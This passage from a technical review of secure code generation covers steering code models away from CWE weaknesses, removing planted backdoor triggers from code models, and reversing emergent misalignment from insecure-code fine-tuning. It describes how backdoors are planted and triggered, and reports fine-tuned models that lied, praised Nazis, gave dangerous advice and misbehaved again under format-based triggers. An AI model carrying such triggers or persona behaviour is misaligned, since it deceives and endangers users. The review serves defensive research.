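|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal (CWE-022) | 32.9 / 30.0 | 72.9 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 25.7 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-079) | 54.9 / 3.9 | 90.2 / 82.3 | 27.5 / 2.0 |
| Code injection (CWE-094) | 51.0 / 37.2 | 25.5 / 27.5 | 23.5 / 11.8 |
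| Certificate checks (CWE-295) | 5.9 / 7.8 | 41.2 / 60.8 | 19.6 / 19.6 |
| Unsafe deserialisation (CWE-502) | 64.7 / 0.0 | 58.8 / 94.1 | 35.3 / 11.8 |

In Llama, vulnerable outputs fell by an average of 26.1 points (the abstract gives 26.9) and correct ones rose by 7.5. Most of the security improvement came from cross-site scripting and unsafe deserialisation. Steering only for security left 19.6 percent of deserialisation programs vulnerable and 54.9 percent correct, and adding the second direction improved both figures. Listing pitfalls in the prompt instead reduced the vulnerable share to 11.8 percent, but only 15.7 percent of programs were correct.

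Yan and Yao chose the number of heads and the strengths on the same questions they used for the final scores, so these results show what DuoSteer can achieve with well-chosen settings. When they chose the settings on separate data, DuoSteer still did better than the original model on four of the five weaknesses. Each weakness also has only 51 to 70 questions, and the increase in certificate errors in Llama comes from a single extra program.

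Yan and Yao rank the methods by multiplying the share of correct programs by the share of safe ones. The product equals the share of programs that are both correct and safe only if the two properties are independent. In the original Llama's code-injection results, 25.5 percent of programs were correct and 49 percent were safe. The product is 12.5 percent, but the share that were both could be anywhere from 0 to 25.5 percent. Functional tests, available for three of the five weaknesses, broadly agreed with GPT-4.1's judgements. They also confirmed that fewer programs worked after steering against cross-site scripting.

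### Directions for unrelated weaknesses

It is still unclear whether a direction for one weakness helps with an unrelated one. CrypSteer's held-out tests cover only cryptography. Mixture of Corrections and DuoSteer build a separate direction for each CWE, so users have to know in advance which weaknesses to target. SCS-Code uses one general direction, but its gains are modest and it did not help with some weaknesses.

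Yu and colleagues reversed all nine correction vectors and applied them together, which should have made the code less secure. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, two of the four versions instead made it slightly more secure than the original, and the other two lowered security by only about a point. Yu and colleagues think the vectors may partly cancel out. If so, adding every known correction at once would not be a safe default.

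Differences in how programmers fix each weakness may explain some of the variation. Yan and Yao found that in most of their deserialisation pairs, the safe version replaced a dangerous function with a safe one, and these replacements were similar. For path traversal, 55 percent of the pairs had no clear pattern. Averaging similar fixes should give a cleaner direction than averaging unrelated ones. But this comparison covers only five weaknesses, and code injection does not fit it well. Its fixes were also mostly replacements, but they used a wider range of functions.

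### Structural flaws and one-word choices

The best moment to intervene may also depend on the flaw. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports an experiment with three code models of 30 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers made small changes to prompts, such as replacing one character, and trained probes to predict whether the resulting program would work and be secure. The probes used the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code.

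Structural flaws were easier to predict than flaws in a single setting. The average score, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, was 0.753 for nine flaws in handling untrusted input, which are usually repaired by adding a check or a conversion step. It was 0.674 for nine flaws that usually depend on one setting, such as a weak algorithm or a short key. The researchers suggest that the model determines the structure of a program early but selects details such as SHA-1 or SHA-256 only when it reaches that token.

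This explanation would favour steering throughout generation, as CrypSteer does, when the flaw is a one-word choice, and acting before the first line when the flaw is a missing check. But the evidence for it is indirect. The researchers sorted the flaws into groups by hand, and the groups overlap. Weak use of the AES cipher scored 0.761 despite being in the group of single settings, perhaps because its repair takes several lines. They also did not train probes on activations recorded during generation, which could show whether the missing information appears later.

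### Control over the vector

Anyone who downloads open weights can leave the steering vector out, as with UNBIND, or reverse it. Reversing CrypSteer's direction in Llama cut the share of secure programs from 62 to 33 percent. A developer who releases the weights would have to build the change into them, as some methods for removing planted triggers do. Users of a closed model cannot add a steering vector themselves, because commercial interfaces do not give them access to the activations.

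Static-analysis guidance avoids this problem because it does not change the model's activations. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) run an analyser after each line, delete any code it flags and add the warning to the prompt before the model continues. On a benchmark built to trigger such warnings, this raised the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that were both working and secure from 52.5 to 64.4 percent. That gain is larger than the one SCS-Code achieved on its own benchmarks, but no form of guidance that Lunghi and colleagues tested helped on all three of their benchmarks.

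## Removing planted triggers from a compromised model

A backdoor is harder to detect than an insecure coding habit, which can be measured on ordinary prompts, because it appears only when the prompt contains its trigger. Suppose a code model writes normal Python but adds the comment `# hello from the garden` whenever the prompt contains the word "marigold". The 164 HumanEval problems would not reveal this unless one of them contained that word. There are also too many possible triggers to try them all. CodeBERT, a small model for analysing code, has a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token sequences.

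The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate:

ASR = (triggered prompts that produce the planted behaviour) / (triggered prompts tested)

If a backdoored model inserts the planted comment in 198 of 200 programs requested with the trigger word "marigold", the trigger's success rate is 99 percent. The same calculation on prompts without the trigger gives the accidental trigger rate, which is close to zero for a well-hidden backdoor. A complete repair would lower the success rate to the accidental trigger rate.

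### Reconstructing the trigger

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, introduced EliBadCode, which reconstructs the likely trigger and then trains the model to ignore it. They designed it for code-understanding models, not generators, and its three tasks are detecting defects, recognising programs that do the same thing, and finding code that matches a query. In defect detection, a trigger might be a variable name that makes the model label faulty code as sound.

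EliBadCode searches for a possible trigger for each label in turn. It inserts a random five-token name into a few dozen clean programs, then uses gradients to find replacement tokens that push the model towards that label. It keeps the best replacement and repeats the process. The attacker's label usually stands out because a short name can push the model towards it on most programs.

EliBadCode uses two shortcuts to make the search practical. It first discards tokens that cannot form part of a legal name in the programming language. For Java, this leaves 15,838 of CodeBERT's tokens and cuts the number of five-token sequences by a factor of about 320. It also inserts the candidate name where the model is least sensitive to changes, because many odd names can alter the answer at a sensitive position, whereas a real trigger works almost anywhere. In one test, choosing the position this way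 reduced the search from 52 rounds to 25.

EliBadCode then fine-tunes only the model's last layer on clean programs, inserting the reconstructed trigger into a fifth of them and keeping their correct labels. The earlier layers probably still detect the trigger, and the last layer learns to ignore it.

EliBadCode cut the average success rate of one attack on defect detection from 99.76 to 2.64 percent. Fine-tuning on the same amount of clean data without the trigger left the rate above 90 percent, so the repair depended on the reconstructed trigger. The loss of accuracy is 0.01 percent in the abstract but 1.2 percentage points in the results table, from 63.8 to 62.6 percent. The repair was less complete in code search. The backdoor had moved malicious code from the middle of the results to about the top 10 percent, and EliBadCode moved it back only to about the top 25 percent.

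A trigger search can try both of a defect detector's possible answers, but a code generator can write any text, so the search would require some idea of the planted behaviour. Sun and colleagues also applied EliBadCode to StarCoder, which can write code, but they used an attack from their code-understanding experiments.

### How NEEDLE edits the weights

NEEDLE, which Kim and colleagues published in October 2026, works on generators but needs other tools to find the trigger. The defender must already know the trigger and its position in the prompt.

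NEEDLE first estimates a backdoor direction at each layer. It averages the model's activations over its responses to 100 ordinary prompts, does the same for triggered copies of those prompts, and takes the difference between the two averages. It then removes any part of the difference that lies along the ordinary average and scales the rest to length 1 to get the direction b. Averaging over the whole response matters, because when Kim and colleagues used only the last token of the prompt, the attack still succeeded every time after they removed the resulting direction from a Gemma model.

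The next step protects the model's ability to refuse harmful requests, which can share directions with the backdoor. NEEDLE compares 100 refusals with 100 compliant responses. The average difference gives one refusal direction, and the main variations around it give three more. These four directions span the refusal subspace. Removing only the first direction from one layer's activations cut Gemma's refusals from 95 to 48 percent, while removing all four cut them to 18 percent.

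If the columns of a matrix R are the four refusal directions, NEEDLE replaces a layer's output matrix W with W′:

u = b − R(Rᵀb)

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

The vector u is the part of the backdoor direction b that lies outside the refusal subspace. Subtracting along u instead of b leaves the refusal components unchanged.

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the backdoor direction is b = (0.8, 0.6), and the only refusal direction is (0, 1). Then u = (0.8, 0) and ‖u‖² = 0.64. If the layer's output is (1, 2), its component along b is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.

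| Edit | Amount subtracted | New output | Component along b | Refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (1, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Plain projection | (1.6, 1.2) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.8 |
| NEEDLE | (2.5, 0) | (−1.5, 2) | 0 | 2 |

Both edits remove the backdoor component, but only NEEDLE keeps the refusal component at 2. To do this, it changes the output by 2.5 units instead of 2. The required change grows as the two directions overlap more, and if b lay entirely inside the refusal subspace, u would be zero and the edit would be impossible.

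Editing one layer also changes the input to every later layer, so the refusal components can still drift. NEEDLE therefore edits the layers in order. After each edit, it fits a correction to the feed-forward matrix that brings the refusal components back towards their original values without adding anything along b.

### Results on planted code

Kim and colleagues tested NEEDLE on versions of Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B with three planted behaviours: an insult, a refusal, and a line of code containing a dummy API key. For the four models with the planted line of code, the table shows attack success for two different triggers and the models' average HumanEval score, all in percent.

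| Defence | Gemma | Qwen | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 / 98.5 | 99.0 / 99.0 | 62.0 |
| NEEDLE | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 63.4 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 98.0 / 95.0 | 98.5 / 99.0 | 60.5 |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger | 84.0 / 91.5 | 85.5 / 90.0 | 62.5 |
| CROW | 2.5 / 0.0 | 95.5 / 87.0 | 54.6 |
| BD-VAX | 29.5 / 12.5 | 74.0 / 33.0 | 62.8 |

CROW trains the model to keep its activations similar from one layer to the next. BD-VAX compares clean and deliberately compromised copies of the model to find suspicious components, suppresses them and then fine-tunes the model. NEEDLE had an advantage over both because it uses the trigger, which neither of them needs.

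NEEDLE's zero rates are strong evidence that the edit worked on these triggers, but each comes from 200 prompts with greedy decoding, so it is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5 percent. The test also counts only exact copies of the planted key, so it would miss a garbled version.

Fine-tuning with the trigger uses the same information as NEEDLE, and it probably did poorly on the planted line because of its training examples. The line appears only when the user asks for code, but the fine-tuning used 100 general prompts, while NEEDLE calculated its direction from coding prompts. The same fine-tuning cut attack success to 1 percent or less on the insult and the refusal, which do not depend on coding requests. Fine-tuning on triggered coding prompts would have been a fairer comparison.

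NEEDLE also changed ordinary behaviour the least. On clean coding prompts, the KL divergence between the models before and after the edit was 0.02 to 0.03 per token, compared with at least 0.05 for the other defences. Across all three planted behaviours, NEEDLE's divergence averaged 0.03 for Gemma and 0.11 for Qwen, while the other defences averaged 0.38 to 0.73. General benchmark scores fell by an average of 0.48 percent of their original values for Gemma and 0.72 percent for Qwen.

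In the four models with the planted line, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response changed by −2.0 to +0.9 percentage points. The code backdoor overlapped little with refusal, so protecting refusal probably mattered less for it than for the other behaviours. In one Gemma model with a planted refusal, the share rose from 6.8 to 15.9 percent. For Qwen, the share fell by an average of 3.7 points across all behaviours, but only because it fell by 28.5 points in one model. It rose by an average of 1.2 points in the other five Qwen models.

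Planted refusals were also the hardest to remove, with up to 15.5 percent of attacks still succeeding in Qwen. Here NEEDLE has to delete a behaviour very close to the one it has to preserve.

Kim and colleagues translated the code backdoor's direction into vocabulary and got words such as "KEY", "SECRET" and "PRIVATE", along with fragments of a trigger. Random directions gave unrelated words. The edit therefore seems specific to the attack, but it might also affect legitimate code that handles keys. The benchmarks do not test such code separately.

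### Weakening a small group of neurons

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (July 2026), Li, Han and colleagues introduce DeCNIP, which combines a search for the trigger with an edit to individual neurons. They tested it on six chat models, with backdoors that made the models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. None of the planted behaviours involved code, and the researchers used HumanEval only to measure utility.

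DeCNIP looks for a three-token string that makes the model process harmful requests as if they were harmless. Most of the strings it finds are gibberish and look nothing like the original trigger, but they work about as well. DeCNIP then compares the average activations in the feed-forward layers with and without the string, and selects neurons whose activation rises sharply or changes sign. With the settings for Llama 2, the rise must be more than 25 percent of the normal value and more than 1 in absolute terms, and only about 0.1 percent of neurons qualify.

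The paper calls the next step pruning, but DeCNIP multiplies the selected neurons' weights by 0.1 instead of setting them to zero. The table shows why. It lists attack success and then the HumanEval score, both in percent, for one of the attacks.

| Weights multiplied by | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 86.5 / 48.9 | 78.5 / 81.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 / 48.5 | 41.7 / 79.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 / 47.9 | 4.7 / 79.3 |
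| 0.01 | 0.3 / 4.5 | 2.4 / 1.3 |
| 0 | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.9 |

Setting the weights to zero removed the backdoor but also nearly all coding ability. The selected neurons are evidently needed for much more than the backdoor, a problem that also arises when researchers zero neurons to suppress memorised text. Only a narrow range of scaling factors is useful. In Qwen3-8B, a factor of 0.25 was too weak to stop the attack, while 0.01 ruined the model.

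Across the five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, average attack success fell from 65.2 to 2.9 percent with the reconstructed triggers and to 2.5 percent with the original ones. The claim of a relative reduction of more than 95 percent is based on these averages. The summary table gives 0.01 percent for Qwen3-8B, but the detailed results for that model average 2.08 percent. The detailed results for all five models give a reduction of 94.9 percent with the reconstructed triggers. Attack success in the sixth model, Llama-2-70B, fell from 56.5 to 7.3 percent, a reduction of 87 percent. Average HumanEval scores in the five smaller models fell by 0.5 to 2.9 points.

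Li and colleagues assume that the defender does not know the trigger, but in their experiments the search accepted a string only if it reached 90 percent of the original trigger's success rate, which a real defender would not know. DeCNIP's search would also need a different objective for most code backdoors. It looks for strings that make a harmful request look harmless. A planted comment in an ordinary program does not do this, so the search would not select for it.

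### Triggers that the defender has not found

Suppose the model with the "marigold" backdoor also has one triggered by "bluebell". A defender who knows only about the first could apply NEEDLE, measure an attack success rate of zero and release a model in which the second still works 99 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues tested each backdoor in a separate model, so it is unknown whether removing one would weaken another. Removing one might weaken the other if both produced the same behaviour, because the direction reflects the planted output as well as the trigger.

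Fragments of a known trigger may also work. When Li and colleagues shortened the planted phrases, the fragments succeeded in 30 to 70 percent of attempts on Llama 2, compared with 66 to 70 percent for the full phrases. They do not give the success rate without a trigger, so some of these successes may come from a general weakening of refusals. A defender would still be wise to test fragments. The evaluation of NEEDLE used only complete triggers.

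### Triggers that nobody planted

Some triggers arise from ordinary training on clean data. In *Securing Code Understanding* (June 2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues, a group that includes much of the EliBadCode team, used EliBadCode's search to look for these triggers in normally trained models. In one example, for the query "Read credentials from file", renaming a variable from `path` to `filename` moved an insecure program with a hard-coded key from sixth to second in CodeBERT's search results.

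These triggers varied widely in strength. In defect detection, they changed 62 to 74 percent of UniXcoder's relevant predictions, but only 3 to 10 percent of CodeT5's. When StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder wrote short summaries of code, the triggers produced the intended wrong word in about 3 to 10 percent of cases.

Chen and colleagues trace many of the triggers to skewed training data. For instance, "filename" appears unusually often in code whose description mentions a file. Deleting this word from a longer trigger removed much of the trigger's effect, while deleting other words usually made little difference. The association is partly reasonable, since code with a variable called `filename` often does deal with files. This makes it hard to distinguish a natural trigger from a useful clue.

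Most defences against planted backdoors did not consistently work on these triggers. The table shows attack success in defect detection, in percent.

| Defence | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 6.4 | 68.1 |
| Activation Clustering | 23.6 | 11.9 | 28.7 |
| KillBadCode | 43.6 | 4.3 | 62.5 |
| DeCE | 47.1 | 11.6 | 68.4 |
| CodePurify | 15.4 | 4.6 | 29.1 |
| Unlearning | 1.9 | 5.7 | 1.2 |

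Activation Clustering and KillBadCode are designed to filter poisoned examples out of the training data, but the data here contained none. DeCE changes the training loss so that the model relies less on triggers, and CodePurify removes suspicious names from the input. Attack success went up in five of the twelve results for these four defences.

Unlearning, which trains the model to ignore triggers that a search has already found, did far better on CodeBERT and UniXcoder. But Chen and colleagues scored every defence with triggers they had found beforehand, so a low score shows that those triggers stopped working, but a new search of the repaired model might find others. Their new search tool, ScanNBT, finds a more varied set of triggers than EliBadCode, which suggests that a single search misses some.

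Natural triggers may also be harder to remove by projection, because NEEDLE needs a clear difference between triggered and ordinary activations to estimate its direction. In the last layer of CodeBERT, planted triggers shifted activations by an average distance of 7.8, compared with 2.8 for natural ones, and programs with natural triggers stayed mixed in with ordinary programs. There are no published results for NEEDLE or DeCNIP on natural triggers.

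## Reversing broad misbehaviour learned from insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python requests answered with insecure code. The users in these examples had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the flaws. The fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that were unrelated to programming and contained no trigger.

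Researchers usually test for this misbehaviour by asking the model open questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions but 6 percent on a wider set of 48, so rates from different sets of questions are not comparable.

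The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for teaching purposes, so the code alone does not explain it. One explanation is that the model also learns what sort of author would slip flaws into a program without being asked.

### How to find a persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for this change inside GPT-4o. The team, based at OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder, the type of network that CircuitGuard uses to find features linked to memorised designs. For an activation h, leaving out constant terms, the autoencoder computes

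z = TopK(W_enc h), h ≈ W_dec z

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction as close to h as possible. OpenAI's autoencoder had 2.1 million features, of which 64 could be active for any one token. OpenAI trained it on activations from the middle layer of the base model, before any fine-tuning on insecure code.

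The researchers then ran the model, before and after fine-tuning, on 44 questions likely to bring out misalignment and averaged each feature's activation over the tokens. They ranked the features by how much this average rose after fine-tuning, averaged across nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.

A feature's activation could rise as a side effect of fine-tuning, so the researchers also tested each feature by steering with it. They added its direction to the original model's activations to see whether misaligned answers appeared, and subtracted it from the misaligned models' activations to see whether such answers stopped. They adjusted the steering strength so that at most 10 percent of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features with the strongest effects.

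The team interpreted these features by reading the texts that activated each one most. The most influential feature, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to prompts for a model to play an unrestricted character. Several others responded to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text. Strengthening a malicious character makes insecure answers more likely, which lowers the loss during fine-tuning on insecure code, but the same character also behaves badly on other subjects.

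The feature may also give early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples contained insecure code. Misaligned answers appeared only when the proportion was much higher, and were still mild at 75 percent.

### The effect of steering

Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain. Subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, including the one trained on insecure code. The OpenAI team plots the size of these effects as curves.

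In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report more exact figures from repeating the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned these models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers instead of the insecure-code dataset. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same field, to cancel out features that rise merely because of the subject.

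Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after harmful fine-tuning. Subtracting a feature in the misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B reduced their misalignment rate to about 1 percent. However, only a fifth of the features selected for steering could induce misalignment. The features that induced it best were not always the best for repair, and the top ones in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to repair all three kinds of misaligned model.

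Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 features drawn at random from those that had shifted most. In three of the models, the highest rate of coherent misaligned answers averaged 0.2 percent or less for the random features, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the selected ones. Steering with an arbitrary feature therefore does not explain the result.

### Repair with a few benign examples

The other repair in the OpenAI study was further fine-tuning on correct answers. The team trained the insecure-code version of GPT-4o for 35 more steps with four examples each, which makes 140 examples, although the paper gives 120. After this training, 0.1 percent of answers (a single ambiguous case) remained misaligned when the examples were secure code, and 0.5 percent when they were correct health advice.

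Benign fine-tuning is much easier than steering because it doesn't require an autoencoder (OpenAI trained its autoencoder on 136 billion tokens) or any intervention when the model runs. It is the better first choice for repairing the model, though steering helps explain what went wrong.

The choice of examples still matters, since the model repaired with secure code ended up less likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from the original subject reverse the harmful lesson more fully, while examples from another subject mainly suppress its spread. This interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence comes from repairing only one model with two datasets.

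Misbehaviour can also survive the repair without showing up on the standard questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The repaired models could pass the standard test, but they still gave some misaligned answers when told to format the answer as a Python string, even after 10,000 conversations. The format resembles the insecure training data and works much like a trigger, although nobody put it there deliberately.

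Mixing benign conversations into the training data from the start had the same weakness. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the data, fewer than 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned without the Python instruction, but 22.3 percent were with it. This matters particularly for code models, because their users routinely ask for output in such formats. But the benign examples were general conversations, so the results do not show whether secure code would have removed the conditional behaviour.

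Surface features of the examples can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) seemed to permanently repair a model trained on risky financial advice with 40 safe examples. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, further risky training could misalign the model again.

### Removing a direction during training

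A developer who suspects the training data can try to prevent the problem instead. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, tested this on the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-32B with the original insecure-code dataset. They first computed a persona direction as the difference of means between misaligned and aligned answers. They then trained the model with LoRA, projecting this direction out of the later layers at every step. They tested the finished model without the projection, so any improvement had to come from the trained weights.

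Misaligned answers fell from 38 to 13 out of 800 (4.75 to 1.6 percent). With a random direction, the rate was 4.4 percent, so disturbing the activations was probably not enough by itself to cause the drop. However, each figure comes from one training run.

Earlier work by Casademunt and colleagues, which Drake and Eberstadt cite, supports the approach. Their concept-ablation fine-tuning uses the same kind of projection, with directions the researchers chose by inspecting the model's features. It cut misalignment about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a specialised code model. They also found that adding 100 benign examples to the training data worked just as well, so projection is most useful when a developer cannot change the data.

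Both methods need a misaligned model to find the direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* instead uses the original model, comparing its activations on the same answer after a description of the answer's author as either reckless or cautious. The differences give up to four directions at each of three layers. Projecting these directions out while training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice cut misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero.

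The table compares these results with those of two other interventions. The figures are percentages of misaligned answers. Only the model in the first row was fine-tuned on code. The financial-advice study used different questions and a different judge, so each result should be compared with its own control.

| Intervention | Training data | Without | With | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
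| Projection during training, 32B | Insecure code | 4.75 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Projection during training, 14B | Risky financial advice | 27.7 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Projection after training, 32B | Bad medical advice | 21.4 | 9.8 | about 22 |
| Subtraction during training, 7B | Bad medical advice | 24.2 | 49.7 | 15.5–19.4 |

Projection after training left nearly half of the misaligned answers in the medical model. Applying it at every layer cut the rate to 3.1 percent but made the answers less coherent. In the financial model, projection after training removed only 36 percent of the misalignment. The direction seems to matter more while the misbehaviour forms than afterwards.

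A direction from one dataset may not repair a model trained on another. When Drake and Eberstadt removed the insecure-code direction from the medical model, its misalignment did not fall. But in earlier experiments on models trained on different kinds of bad advice, a direction from one model removed 78 and 90 percent of the misalignment in two others. This may be because advice models resemble each other more than they resemble a model trained on code.

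The rate of misalignment also depends on the training method. Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 3.4 percent of the time after LoRA training on insecure code, and 0.3 percent after full fine-tuning on the same code. Drake and Eberstadt argue that LoRA has too little capacity to learn the coding task separately, so it uses the existing persona as a shortcut. But full fine-tuning does not always prevent misalignment. It led to about 22 percent misaligned answers when the training data was bad medical advice, and OpenAI's full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o.

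Inoculation is a form of prevention that needs fewer resources. It adds a statement to the training prompts describing the insecure code as a legitimate exercise. In the same LoRA experiment, it cut misalignment from 4.75 percent to zero. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained with such statements could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the statement, even if the prompt was harmless or meant the opposite.

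### Why subtraction can backfire

In the last row of the table, pushing the model away from the persona during training doubled its misalignment, which seems paradoxical. Drake and Eberstadt ran this experiment, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also discusses it. In their first training run, the rate rose from 24.0 to 37.8 percent with a moderate push and to 51.2 percent with a push twice as strong. The averages in the table come from three runs, and the rate rose by at least 23 percentage points in each.

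The proposed explanation is that the weights learn to compensate for the subtraction. Suppose the model fits the medical answers best when its activation has a persona component of 3. If the experimenter subtracts 4 at every training step, the weights have to produce 7 to leave 3. When the subtraction stops after training, the component is 7, so the persona is stronger than the 3 that ordinary training would have produced.

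Projecting out a direction during training sets the activation along it to zero, whatever value the weights produce. Producing a larger value therefore doesn't improve the fit, and the training signal along the direction is also zero, so the model has to fit the data in some other way. Adding the persona vector during training can also help, because it supplies the activation that the weights would otherwise need to produce. Runjin Chen and colleagues have used this method, which they call preventative steering.

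The two papers disagree about what caused the backfire. Drake and Eberstadt partly blame the data. They think the persona is only a shortcut for learning insecure code, but part of a wider solution for learning openly harmful medical advice. The other paper attributes the backfire to subtraction, which can make the persona component strongly negative, while projection only sets it to zero. Its own success with openly harmful financial advice supports this view, but that experiment used LoRA on a 14-billion-parameter model, and the backfire occurred with full fine-tuning of a smaller one.

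The same paper also points out that Drake and Eberstadt reduced misalignment from training on medical advice by projecting out a direction. But they did this after training, when the weights could no longer adapt to the projection. Projecting the direction out during the 7-billion-parameter medical training run would be a fairer test.

### Whether the model still writes insecure code

A model can stop giving malicious answers to general questions and still write insecure code. The standard questions contain no programming tasks, so a low misalignment score does not show whether the model still writes insecure code. For example, repairing GPT-4o with health advice almost eliminated its misaligned answers, but it still wrote more insecure code than the model repaired with secure examples.

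A model can also learn to write insecure code with little broader misbehaviour, even without any repair. After Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B on insecure code, about 21 percent of the code it wrote was insecure, roughly twice the rate in the comparison model. Its rate of misaligned answers rose only from 0.5 to 1.7 percent, a difference that was not quite statistically significant.

The paper also reports that the narrow coding skill survived projection during training, but the evidence for this is weak. After projection, 8.0 percent of the model's code was insecure, compared with 10.4 percent for the random control. In the inoculation experiment, the paper describes a drop from the untreated model's 27.8 percent to 9.7 percent as a reduction in insecure coding. In another experiment with full fine-tuning, a model trained on secure code ended at 9.7 percent and one trained on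 insecure code at 10.8 percent, so a rate of 8 percent hardly shows whether a model learned to write insecure code.

In the financial-advice experiment, by contrast, about 90 percent of the model's answers on financial questions followed the reckless training examples before the projection, and none did afterwards. This would be welcome if the aim were to remove both problems, but the two results are not independent because the same alignment score determined both. The projection may also have removed the model's ability to portray a reckless character at all, but the experiment did not test this.

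A repaired code model therefore needs a separate test of whether it writes secure code for ordinary programming requests. If it still writes insecure code, training it on secure examples or steering it with a security direction addresses the problem more directly than removing a persona does.

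## Whether removed behaviour comes back

A repaired model can pass every test and still show the harmful behaviour again after further training, and companies often fine-tune open-weight models on their own code. If about 140 benign examples can repair a misaligned GPT-4o, a similarly small amount of training might undo a repair.

Removed behaviour can return in three ways. Fine-tuning on the forgotten material may teach the behaviour again. Fine-tuning on other text may revive behaviour that was never erased from the model. The model may also infer the behaviour from its other knowledge, without further training.

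The risk that a removed behaviour returns depends on the behaviour. Someone whose training data contains a leaked key already has the key, so the danger is that training on other text could make the model produce it again. An outdated library call could return much more easily, because a company's own repositories may contain many examples of it.

### Relearning forgotten text

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to make the general-purpose model Yi-6B forget scientific abstracts and code from GitHub. Over 100 successive unlearning requests, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.90 percent to 0.00. Brief fine-tuning on the same set raised it back to 78.21 percent.

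Attempts to recover the text without retraining almost entirely failed. Quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits, left accuracy at 0.00 percent. Putting five examples from the forget set in the prompt gave 0.01 percent. Reworded prompts gave 0.03 percent, as did a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's restrictions.

This is weak evidence that a well-made removal would withstand clever prompts, because the model had collapsed. In a similar run with a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 39.6 percent to zero, then returned to 39.9 percent after relearning. The unlearning had not targeted arithmetic, and the relearning data consisted of abstracts and code, so much of what came back was general ability. Earlier work that Xu and colleagues cite recovered forgotten knowledge through quantisation and prompting, and Hakimi and colleagues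 recovered passages from models that still worked just by sampling more outputs.

The choice of relearning data made a large difference. The table shows percentage accuracy on the forget set after training on three kinds of text. Amounts of text are relative to the size of the forget set, and the retain set comes from the same fields.

| Amount of data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
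|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 67.28 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 30% | 75.77 | 11.24 | 6.48 |
| 60% | 77.13 | 45.24 | 38.83 |
| 100% | 79.20 | 75.86 | 65.66 |

A tenth of the forgotten text restored most of the accuracy, while the same amount of other text had almost no effect. With larger amounts, however, even unrelated text brought back most of it. (The last figure for the forget set differs slightly from 78.21, although the paper describes the two tests in the same way.)

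It is unclear how much of this recovery comes from memory of the particular texts. The accuracy figure appears to be the share of tokens predicted correctly, so a model that had never seen the texts would also score well above zero. The original model scored 65.5 percent on the retain set, about the same as the 65.66 percent that unrelated text restored on the forget set. General language ability could explain most of that result, but the experiment has no control model trained without the forget set to measure how much.

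Training and testing on the same text also inflates recovery. In some runs, relearning raised accuracy on the forget set to as much as 4.9 points above the original model's. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning may improve the model's internal representations. A simpler explanation is that relearning trained the model on the test material again.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

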